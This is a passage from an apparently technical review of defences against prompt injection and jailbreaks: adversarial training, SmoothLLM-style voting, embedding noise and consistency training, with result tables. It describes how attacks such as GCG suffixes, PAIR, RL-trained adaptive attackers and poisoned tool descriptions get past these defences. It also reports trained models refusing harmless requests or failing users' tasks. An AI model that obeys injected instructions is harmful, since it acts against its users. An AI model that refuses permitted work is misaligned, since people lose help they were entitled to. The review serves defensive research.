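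The continuous versions may have done slightly worse against static attacks because every injection they trained on contained tuned vectors, whereas the test injections were plain text. Dékány and colleagues saw something similar with jailbreaks, where training on too many modified requests could make models less resistant to plain ones. Mixing in some plain injections might help, but none of Chen and colleagues' six versions was trained that way.

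The lost utility may also come from how CAPO uses the reference model, the frozen copy of the original model that DPO compares with the model being trained. DPO normally gives both models the same input, but CAPO gives the frozen copy the unmodified prompt because Xhonneux and colleagues found that training became unstable when both models received the changed embeddings.

The larger gap in this evidence is that Chen and colleagues reported only static ASRs for the continuous versions. A low static ASR doesn't imply robustness to adaptive attacks. The text-trained baseline had a static ASR of 1.8%, but three adaptive attacks succeeded against it in 84.6% to 95.1% of cases. A continuous version with a static ASR of 4% could be much more robust to adaptive attacks than the baseline, or no more robust. The margin argument predicts a benefit mainly against optimised injections, but this experiment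 didn't measure that benefit. It also covered only one model and one loss.

If the jailbreak results are a guide, the benefit would be greater against GCG than against attacks that search for persuasive wording. The three adaptive attacks that broke the baseline all used other language models to write the injections. Testing the six continuous versions against both GCG and one of these attacks would show whether the versions had become more robust in a way that static templates don't detect.

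### Other experiments close to this one

No other published experiment appears to test continuous adversarial training against indirect injection. The nearest is *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026), which used latent adversarial training to stop a model from repeating sensitive details in private documents. Combined with a monitor that rewrote leaking replies, the training kept leakage negligible and reduced utility by less than six points. But the attacker was the person asking the questions, as in a jailbreak, and the monitor provided part of the protection.

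*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) optimises embeddings to defend the model rather than attack it. The developer trains about five new vectors to place before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The training injections are ordinary text, so training has no inner loop to search for stronger ones.

Other researchers have kept the two loops but searched over text instead of embeddings. *LocalAlign* (2026) generates injections intended to be close to the limit of what the model resists. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that adversarial training on injections also gave protection with tools not used in training. So even if adversarial training on embeddings failed to reduce prompt injection, adversarial training on text could still work.

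### Why the jailbreak results might not carry over

Harmful requests share features that a model can learn to detect. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) attributes its method's success against jailbreaks partly to a wider separation between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless instructions. This separation helps little against prompt injections, because an injection needn't contain a harmful request.

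The right response to a prompt injection is also harder to learn than a refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues could train the model to give the same apology to every harmful request, but a model that encounters an injection has to carry on with the user's task, which differs every time.

The role a model assigns to a piece of text matters more for injection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors) to measure how far models mistook untrusted text for text from a more trusted source. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The style of the text had more influence than the markers that gave its true source.

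Where an injection appears also affects how often it succeeds. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% in retrieved text. Training a small Qwen model on injections presented in different ways cut the success rate of attacks in retrieved text from 65.5% to 6.1%. Small changes to the embeddings leave an injection in the same place and much the same style, so training on them gives the model little practice with injections in other places or styles.

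Latent adversarial training might work better than adversarial training on embeddings. If a model represents roles in its internal vectors, an inner loop could push the vectors of an injected sentence towards those of a user's message, and an outer loop could train the model to ignore the sentence anyway. But if the inner loop made the injected sentence indistinguishable from a user's message, the model would also learn to ignore real users.

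One advantage of searching over embeddings for injections is that it doesn't need a model to score the attempts. The search can follow the probability of the attacker's chosen response, even when that probability is still very low. An injection usually needs a specific action, whereas a jailbreak can succeed with any of many harmful responses. The Gemini team had difficulty adapting a text-based jailbreak search to injections because the scoring model ranked the attempts poorly.

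## Does averaging over perturbed copies of a prompt stop injections?

Averaging over perturbed copies can stop attacks that depend on finely tuned strings. It probably does little against a plainly worded injection, which a model can still follow when some of the letters are wrong. Averaging doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can use it with any model, including one available only as an online service. Nearly all the experiments test jailbreaks rather than injections.

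### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that the suffixes GCG produces are fragile. Replacing about 10% of a suffix's characters at random could bring its attack success rate (ASR) below 1%. Their defence exploits this in four steps:

1. A program makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes $q$% of the characters in each at random. It can swap scattered characters for random ones, overwrite a single run of neighbouring characters, or insert extra ones.
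2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not.
4. If more than half the answers are jailbroken, the program returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

The program alters the whole prompt, because it doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

Without a defence, GCG attacks succeeded in 98% of cases on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt, the attack success rate fell below 1% on both models. Two copies with 10% of the characters swapped reduced it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. These models date from 2023, and later tests found somewhat weaker protection for Vicuna, with attack success rates of 7% to 9%.

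Robey and colleagues also tried a version of GCG adapted to their defence, but it did no better than the ordinary one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger adaptive attack that did do better. It searched for suffixes without using gradients and ran every candidate through the complete defended system. Against SmoothLLM, 32% to 38% of prompts on three models no longer got a refusal. Chen, Wei and colleagues warn that even this may understate the weakness, because random changes make a working suffix hard to find but don't show that none exists.

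Ten copies require ten model calls, far fewer than the roughly 256,000 that GCG makes to produce one suffix. Changing 5% of the characters also lowered accuracy on a test of physical common sense, from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

### When a vote helps

Suppose there are ten copies, so the attack needs at least six of them. If it works on each altered copy with probability $p$, it wins the vote with probability

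$$\sum_{j=6}^{10} \binom{10}{j} p^j (1-p)^{10-j}$$

| Attack works on one copy | Attack wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% |
| 30% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 37.7% |
| 70% | 85.0% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

If an attack usually fails on an altered copy, the vote almost eliminates it, but if it usually works, the vote makes it almost certain to succeed. Voting therefore helps only if the perturbation makes the attack fail on most copies. If the budget email contains a plain request to forward an invoice, a few wrong letters will usually leave the request readable, and the model will follow it on most of the copies.

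Tests with PAIR's plain-language jailbreaks support the same conclusion. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports that SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model from 94% to 7%, but PAIR's only from 84.1% to 65.8%. Robey and colleagues had reported larger effects on PAIR, with its success rate falling by half on Vicuna and GPT-4 and by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. In a later test on GPT-3.5, PAIR's rate fell only from 56% to 34%.

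### What the guarantees cover

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing, a method that comes with a mathematical guarantee for classifiers. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input and takes the majority decision. If the classifier gives that decision on a share $p_A$ of noisy copies, no change to the input shorter than

$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

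can overturn it. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give a more general version for other voting thresholds. Unlike the margin radius $m/L$, this one doesn't require anyone to know the network's Lipschitz constant, because the averaging itself limits how fast the decision can change.

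For text, the noise can consist of hiding each token with probability $\beta$. Chen and colleagues, who ran the stronger attack on SmoothLLM, derive the guarantee for this case too. If an attacker changes $d$ tokens, a copy of the attacked text looks exactly like a copy of the clean text whenever the noise hides all $d$, which happens with probability $\beta^d$. The share of copies with the right decision is therefore at least

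$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

Suppose the system hides 90% of the tokens in each copy and decides correctly on every clean copy. If an attacker changes six tokens, at least 53% of the copies are guaranteed to still give the correct decision. For an injection of 20 tokens, the guarantee falls to 12%, which is not a majority. Hiding 90% of the tokens would also prevent the model from summarising an email, because it would see only a tenth of the text.

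Using random token replacement, Chen and colleagues obtained certificates that in practice cover similarly few token changes. They covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens for a detector built on GPT-4o, and 6.41 for one built on Llama 3 8B when the attacker could only alter a suffix. Both detectors classify requests as harmful or harmless. *CluCERT* (2025) also votes over class labels and certifies only sparse word changes.

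A certificate can cover a longer injection if it counts whole documents instead of tokens. *SMSR* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's stored memory, where the attacker controls a limited number of entries. In a made-up example, the agent retrieves ten entries, one of them written by the attacker, and each copy of the prompt keeps three at random. Each copy then has a 30% chance of containing the injection. Even if the injection works every time it appears, it wins a ten-copy vote only 4.7% of the time. The method works against plain injections as well as tuned ones, because most copies don't contain the injection. But it can't protect a user who asks about a single email, and the vote may also discard a fact that only one entry contains.

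SmoothLLM's own guarantee has no limit on the length of the suffix, but it depends on the suffix being $k$-unstable, so that the attack fails once $k$ of its characters change. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the random changes hit at least $k$ characters of the suffix. The defence then succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

An attacker can write text that isn't fragile, and even GCG suffixes don't fully meet the condition. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) measured how the attack success rate (ASR) changes with the number of altered characters on two 7-billion-parameter models. The ASR fell roughly exponentially instead of dropping to zero at some threshold. For swaps on Llama 2, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3%.

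They therefore allow for a share $\varepsilon$ of the altered copies still being jailbroken. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the program changes 24. With $k = 6$, at least six of the changes must fall in the suffix, which happens about 97.8% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\alpha$ is then at least $0.95 \times 0.978 \approx 0.93$, and the attack succeeds in a ten-copy vote only about 0.002% of the time.

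That figure is probably too optimistic, because Kumarappan and Mehrotra take $\varepsilon$ from an average over many prompts. If every suffix works on 5% of copies, the vote stops almost all of them. The average is also 5% if one suffix in 20 works on every copy and the rest work on none, but then the vote never stops that one suffix. The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. For a plain injection that still works after most typos, $\varepsilon$ would be close to 1 and the guarantee would be worthless.

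### Repairing the copies

Random typos produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, which makes its answers worse. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. The method alters characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy, for instance by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or translating it. The model answers the repaired copies. If most of these answers comply with the request, the user gets an answer to the original prompt; otherwise, the user gets a refusal.

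The table shows results for the best version, which learns to choose a suitable repair for each prompt. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The last column gives the share of ordinary prompts on which the model followed the instructions.

| Model | Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
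| Vicuna 7B | SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Disrupt-and-Rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

The repair recovers most of the lost usefulness and further weakens the plain-language attacks. When Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the defended models, its success rate rose only slightly, to 22% on Vicuna and 12% on Qwen2.5. Using ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for one.

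The "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about the vote. It states that the defence succeeds with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ if a single copy defeats the attack with probability

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N} \ln \frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89. This is stricter than necessary, since the exact binomial sum gives a threshold of about 0.70. The theorem also doesn't establish whether any real attack meets the condition. Lin and colleagues argue that heavier disruption raises $\alpha$ at a rate given by a Lipschitz constant, but such a constant only limits how fast $\alpha$ can rise and doesn't ensure that it rises.

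The repair could even be counterproductive against injections. A program that corrects the spelling in the budget email will also correct it in the injected request to forward the invoice. If a language model does the rewriting, the injection might hijack that model as well.

### Adding noise to embeddings

Hase and colleagues' method, RESTA, adds the noise to the prompt's embeddings instead of its characters. The model processes ten noisy copies in parallel and predicts a next token for each. RESTA appends the most common prediction to the reply and to every copy. After 20 tokens, the voting stops and the model continues the reply using the prompt without noise. They reason that a reply that opens with a refusal usually remains one.

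One form of the noise changes only the length of each token's vector, in the hope that the direction carries most of the meaning. The table shows results for this form on Vicuna 13B at a noise level of 1.0. AlpacaEval scores are win rates against stored replies from Vicuna 13B, and IFEval tests whether replies follow precise instructions.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
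| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

At a noise level of 0.4, RESTA scored 60.5% on AlpacaEval and 44.4% on IFEval, close to the undefended model's scores, but the PAIR attack succeeded in half of cases.

Stopping the voting after 20 tokens makes sense for jailbreaks but much less for injections. An assistant can begin with a good summary and forward the invoice later, when the voting has stopped and the assistant is reading the original email again. A developer would have to continue the voting until the reply and all its tool calls were finished.

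### Tests on injected text

No published experiment appears to test the full version of SmoothLLM, Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing or RESTA on indirect prompt injection. *From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It applied SmoothLLM's 5% character swaps to a system that lets a model choose among thousands of outside tools. The attacker publishes a malicious tool whose description combines an optimised suffix, which makes a search program (the retriever) more likely to offer the tool to the model, with plain language urging the model to use it.

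| Model | Swaps | Retriever offered the tool | Model called the tool | Share of offers that led to a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 99.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 41.7% | 39.9% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 99.2% | 82.0% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 31.1% | 18.8% | 60% |

The swaps disrupted the tuned part far more than the plain part. When shown the malicious tool, GPT-4o mini still called it 96% of the time. Llama 3 called it 60% of the time, perhaps because a small model copes less well with misspelt text. The swaps also made it harder for the retriever to find legitimate tools. Wang and colleagues don't describe a vote, but at these success rates per copy, a ten-copy vote would have helped the attacker against both models.

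*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing untrusted text, combined with extracting the parts relevant to the task, on Gemini 2.5 Flash in AgentDojo. Together, the two defences lowered the attack success rate from 13.3% to 11.3%, a difference of about five attacks out of 240. The share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 80% to 50%. The test used a single rewritten copy. Voting over several might have recovered some of the lost tasks, but it could hardly have helped much against injections that survived the rewriting.

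### Voting on replies and tool calls

SmoothLLM can count votes because its judge only has to distinguish harmful replies from refusals and harmless ones. For injections, the judge would have to check whether each reply went beyond what the user wanted. *SecInfer* (2025), a defence against injections, samples several replies using different system prompts and random decoding. For open-ended tasks, it groups replies with similar meanings and uses a language model to choose among them according to the user's instruction, but that model would also need protection from injections.

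Tool calls are harder to combine because they often need exact wording or identifiers. If a program changes 10% of the characters in an email, a 20-character address stays intact in only about 12% of copies. The assistant might choose to send a reply for most copies, but to different addresses. The system could vote on the type of action and take the address from the original email, but the attacker may have written that address. The system must also finish the vote before taking any action, because otherwise each copy could trigger a separate email.

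## Can a model be trained to respond as if the injection were absent?

A model can be trained to do this to some extent. Consistency training teaches a model to behave on an altered prompt as it already does on the clean version. In the main test on prompt injection, this cut the success rate of static attacks to below 8% on three of five models. But each defended model still failed more than a third of the test cases when the attacker had been trained against it.

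### Matching the reply

One form of consistency training works on the model's output. It goes by the name of bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), because it began in 2024 as a way to make models' reasoning less biased. For the budget email, it would work as follows:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and gives it the clean email.
2. The frozen copy writes a summary, $y$.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write the same summary when the email contains the request to forward the invoice.

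With $\theta_0$ for the frozen weights and $\theta$ for the weights in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{inj}}, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Averaged over many sampled summaries, this loss equals the KL divergence of $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}})$ from $p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$, plus a term that training can't change. So BCT directly penalises departures from injection invariance, measured over whole replies. But training lowers the divergence only on the pairs the developer supplies, so it doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate (ASR) on other injections.

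### Matching the internal vectors

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a second form, activation consistency training (ACT), which compares internal vectors instead of replies. Let $h_\theta(x)[l,t]$ be the vector at layer $l$ and token $t$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{l} \sum_{t \in S} \big\| h_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})[l,t] - h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{clean}})[l,t] \big\|^2$$

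where $S$ is a set of tokens that both prompts share. The clean vectors come from the frozen copy, so training can only move the injected prompt's vectors towards them and not the other way round.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching the vectors would help. They used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and overwrote the model's vectors with those from the same question without the suggestion. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the overwriting. Overwriting the vectors at only one layer gave 65%, which is why ACT matches them at every layer.

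Training on every token position made the model's behaviour diverge, so Irpan and colleagues restricted $S$ to the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. If the injection is the last thing in the email, this run consists of the chat template's closing tokens, which end the user's message and open the assistant's turn. Reasoning models have about six of these tokens. Including earlier positions would add little, because each position draws only on those before it, so the injected text can't affect the tokens that precede it.

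If the vectors at the last tokens of the prompt matched those for the clean email at every layer, the reply would begin exactly the same way. But every later token can still attend to the injected request, so the model could write a good summary and then forward the invoice. Irpan and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the remaining failures when they overwrote the vectors.

### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

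Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One target was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Gemma 3 27B originally avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 67.8% of questions, which rose to 80.1% with ACT and 79.5% with BCT. Its accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, also rose slightly. Gemini already avoided the suggestion on 86.0% of questions, and gained 0.7 points with ACT and 3.2 with BCT.

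Using the model's own replies as targets was important. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Training on its own replies lowered the score only to 89.1%.

The jailbreak training used 830 to 1,330 pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The table shows the attack success rate on two sets of jailbreaks, and the share of requests the model answered in two sets of harmless requests chosen because they look harmful. DPO is the preference training described earlier, with the clean reply as the preferred one.

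| Model | Training | ClearHarm ASR | WildguardTest ASR | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 86.0% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
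| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT, but on Gemini it also caused many more refusals of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues give two possible reasons for ACT's weaker protection. A jailbreak that adds text at the end of the prompt shortens the run of shared tokens, which leaves ACT less to train on. They also speculate that ACT teaches the model to detect unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses.

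BCT and ACT seem to change the model in different ways. In a sycophancy experiment, BCT moved the vectors for clean and altered prompts further apart even as the replies became more alike, and ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss. Using both on Gemini gave an average jailbreak success rate of 6.6%, no better than the 5.7% from BCT alone.

### The test on prompt injection

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied both methods to injections in five open-weight reasoning models. BCT has to train these models to reproduce thousands of tokens of reasoning per example, while the ACT loss still covers only the end of the prompt.

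They used 500 pairs of clean and injected prompts. In 90% of the pairs the injection was a plain instruction at a random place in the data, and in the rest it followed a forged reply from the assistant. Another 500 ordinary prompts went into a second loss term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{injected}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

The benign term is the same ACT or BCT loss, but with the same clean prompt given to both the trained model and the original, so it measures how far the trained model has drifted. For ACT, $\lambda$ was 1 on four models and 2 on GPT-OSS 20B.

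The static attacks came from AlpacaFarm, SEP and Open-Prompt-Injection (OPI), a benchmark of classification tasks with five styles of injection. For the adaptive attack, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write text to add to the data in AlpacaFarm tasks. They trained a new attacker against each defended model, with about 19,200 attempts, and rewarded it mainly for making the target begin its reply with a chosen word. Each attacker then wrote eight additions for each of 108 new tasks, and an attack counted as a success if any of the eight worked.

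The table gives the static attack success rates, the adaptive attack success rate, and two measures of utility: accuracy on OPI's tasks without an injection, and accuracy on MMLU. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | OPI ASR | AlpacaFarm ASR | SEP ASR | Adaptive ASR | OPI accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 47.0 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 60.9 |
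| Qwen3 1.7B | ACT | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 63.0 | 68.3 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | BCT | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 80.6 | 78.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 45.4 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 96.3 | 81.2 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | ACT | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 59.3 | 80.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | BCT | 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 94.4 | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | None | 56.7 | 90.6 | 96.5 | 90.9 | 69.6 | 75.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | ACT | 16.5 | 34.2 | 31.7 | 49.5 | 66.8 | 73.3 |
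| Phi-4-reasoning | BCT | 13.6 | 17.8 | 45.2 | 42.6 | 6.7 | 58.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 41.3 | 80.3 | 73.2 | 100.0 | 88.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | ACT | 29.6 | 39.3 | 21.7 | 37.0 | 72.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | BCT | 4.4 | 27.6 | 14.7 | 57.4 | 86.0 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 24.4 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 100.0 | 90.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | ACT | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 96.3 | 89.3 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | BCT | 0.1 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 98.1 | 89.1 | 68.3 |

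The static results alone would be misleading. Gemma 4 looks almost immune to static attacks after either kind of training, but the trained adaptive attacker succeeded against both versions nearly every time. On Qwen3 8B, the two methods have similar static results, yet the adaptive attack succeeded in 59.3% of cases against ACT and 94.4% against BCT. On GPT-OSS, BCT had a lower attack success rate than ACT on all three static benchmarks, including 4.4% compared with 29.6% on OPI, but a higher rate under adaptive attack, at 57.4% compared with 37.0%.

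This may be partly because the training pairs contained only plain instructions and forged replies, while the attacker's starting examples also included false claims of authority.

ACT had a lower adaptive ASR than BCT on four of the five models, although the difference on Gemma 4 is negligible. BCT had the lower rate on Phi-4, but the difference is within the margin of error. The comparison may favour ACT, because Shah and colleagues tuned several of its training settings for each model but used mostly the same BCT recipe throughout.

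Even the adaptive figures probably understate the risk. The trained attacker had eight tries per task and succeeded against the ACT version of GPT-OSS on about 35% of 208 tasks, 100 of which it had trained on and 108 of which were new. The four static templates averaged 39.3% on the same tasks, so at least one of them succeeded more often than the trained attacker.

### Robustness or failure to answer

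Shah and colleagues describe utility as roughly preserved except for BCT on Phi-4, but several of the losses are large. ACT lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by 16.7 points on OPI's tasks and 8.2 points on MMLU, and it lowered Qwen3 1.7B's by 11.7 points on OPI. BCT left Phi-4 with 6.7% accuracy on OPI. Other settings preserved more of Phi-4's utility but made it less resistant to the adaptive attacker. The best case is ACT on Qwen3 8B, which lost 0.8 points on OPI and 3.5 on MMLU.

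Some of the resistance to adaptive attacks also comes from replies that didn't do what the user asked. Shah and colleagues measured the share of tasks for which at least one of the eight attacked replies avoided the attacker's word and did what the user asked. For the ACT version of GPT-OSS, this was 39.8%, the same as with no defence. All eight attacks failed on 63.0% of the tasks, so on at least 23% of the tasks, the model resisted every attack but never completed the user's task. For the BCT version of Phi-4, the same calculation gives at least 35%.

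On 68.5% of tasks, the BCT version of GPT-OSS gave a good reply to at least one attack. By this measure it was more useful under attack than the ACT version, even though attacks succeeded against it more often. A small language model judged whether each reply did the user's task, so these figures are rough.

On Qwen3 8B, Shah and colleagues also tried SecAlign's preference training with the same 500 injected examples. The resulting model had an ASR of 56.5% on AlpacaFarm, compared with 0.7% for ACT and 2.5% for BCT. The comparison is unfair to SecAlign because its developers didn't design it for reasoning models and the preference training had no benign examples. Still, the result suggests that consistency training can get more out of a small data set.

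### Why ACT stops jailbreaks better than injections

Shah and colleagues ran a similar comparison on jailbreaks, with about 100 pairs per model, and ACT worked much better there. The adaptive attacker never succeeded against the ACT version of Qwen3 8B, even with up to 40 attempts per request and a larger attacking model, but it succeeded on 30% of requests against the BCT version. On injections, the adaptive ASR against the ACT version of the same model was 59.3%.

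Further experiments suggest a reason. The researchers took the average change that ACT had made to the vectors at the end of the prompt, and added it to the undefended Qwen3 8B while it processed jailbreaks. At the highest strength, the model refused all of them. Subtracting the same vector from the ACT version cut its refusal rate to about 1%. On this model, ACT seems to have moved the vectors for jailbreaks along a single direction that leads to refusal. The effect was weaker or less clear-cut on the other four models.

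With ACT, the refusal also seems to be settled before the model starts reasoning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that favoured compliance, every ACT version still refused at least 98% of jailbreaks, while most BCT versions complied. This may explain why ACT beat BCT here but lost to it in Irpan and colleagues' tests, which did not include reasoning.

Prompt injections have no standard correct reply like refusal, because the right reply depends on the user's task. A shift in a single direction at the end of the prompt can't produce every such reply, though it might make the model attend less to instructions in the data. Shah and colleagues looked for such a direction only in the jailbreak models.

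All their injection tests involved a single exchange with no tools, and they didn't try gradient-based attacks such as GCG. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) has since extended consistency training to agents that take many steps with tools, but it covers only static attacks.

### Training on the model's own replies

Like PPCL, BCT trains the model only to continue good replies, so the model never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this by letting the model write the reply itself. For each token $y_t$ that the model writes in response to the altered prompt, the loss adds

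$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{alt}}, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, y_{<t})$$

The frozen copy reads the clean prompt and only scores the reply. The sum of these terms, averaged over replies, is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from BCT's.

In the earlier budget email example, which uses invented numbers, the model forwards the invoice with probability 0.70 when it reads the injected email and 0.01 when it reads the clean one. If it forwards the invoice during training, the penalty is $\ln(0.70/0.01) \approx 4.2$. If it writes the summary, the penalty is $\ln(0.30/0.99) \approx -1.2$. The expected penalty is 2.6, compared with 1.1 for the direction BCT uses. The on-policy loss is therefore especially high when the model often does something it would almost never have done without the injection.

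Han and colleagues tested sycophancy, jailbreaks and warnings about everyday hazards, but not prompt injection. Averaged over three models, BCT reduced the share of questions on which the model gave the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 11.2%, and the on-policy version reduced it to 8.1%. The table shows the results of the jailbreak training under adaptive attack and scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (competition maths) and IFEval.

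| Model | Training | Adaptive ASR | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | On-policy | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
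| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | BCT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | On-policy | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The on-policy version was at least as robust as BCT on every model and usually kept more utility. The loss was still more than "minimal" for Qwen3 8B, which dropped about 20 points on both GPQA and MATH-500. BCT's perfect defence on GPT-OSS means very little, because a GPQA score of 3.5% is far below chance and suggests that the model mostly refused or failed to answer.

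Shah and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS with BCT against jailbreaks, and its MMLU score fell by only 2.4 points. Their training included the benign term, whereas Han and colleagues describe a jailbreak training set of 100 harmful requests and nothing else. This may account for much of the difference. On-policy training also takes longer, about 16 hours for the three jailbreak models compared with 0.3 hours for BCT.

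### Matching attention

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried two more places to compare the prompts. One method matches the vectors inside each layer's MLP, the part that processes every position separately. The other, AttCT, matches the attention weights. If $A_t^{l,h}$ is how head $h$ in layer $l$ distributes its attention at shared token $t$, the AttCT loss is the average over all heads, layers and shared tokens of

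$$\mathrm{JS}\big(A_{t,\text{clean}}^{l,h},\, A_{t,\text{alt}}^{l,h}\big)$$

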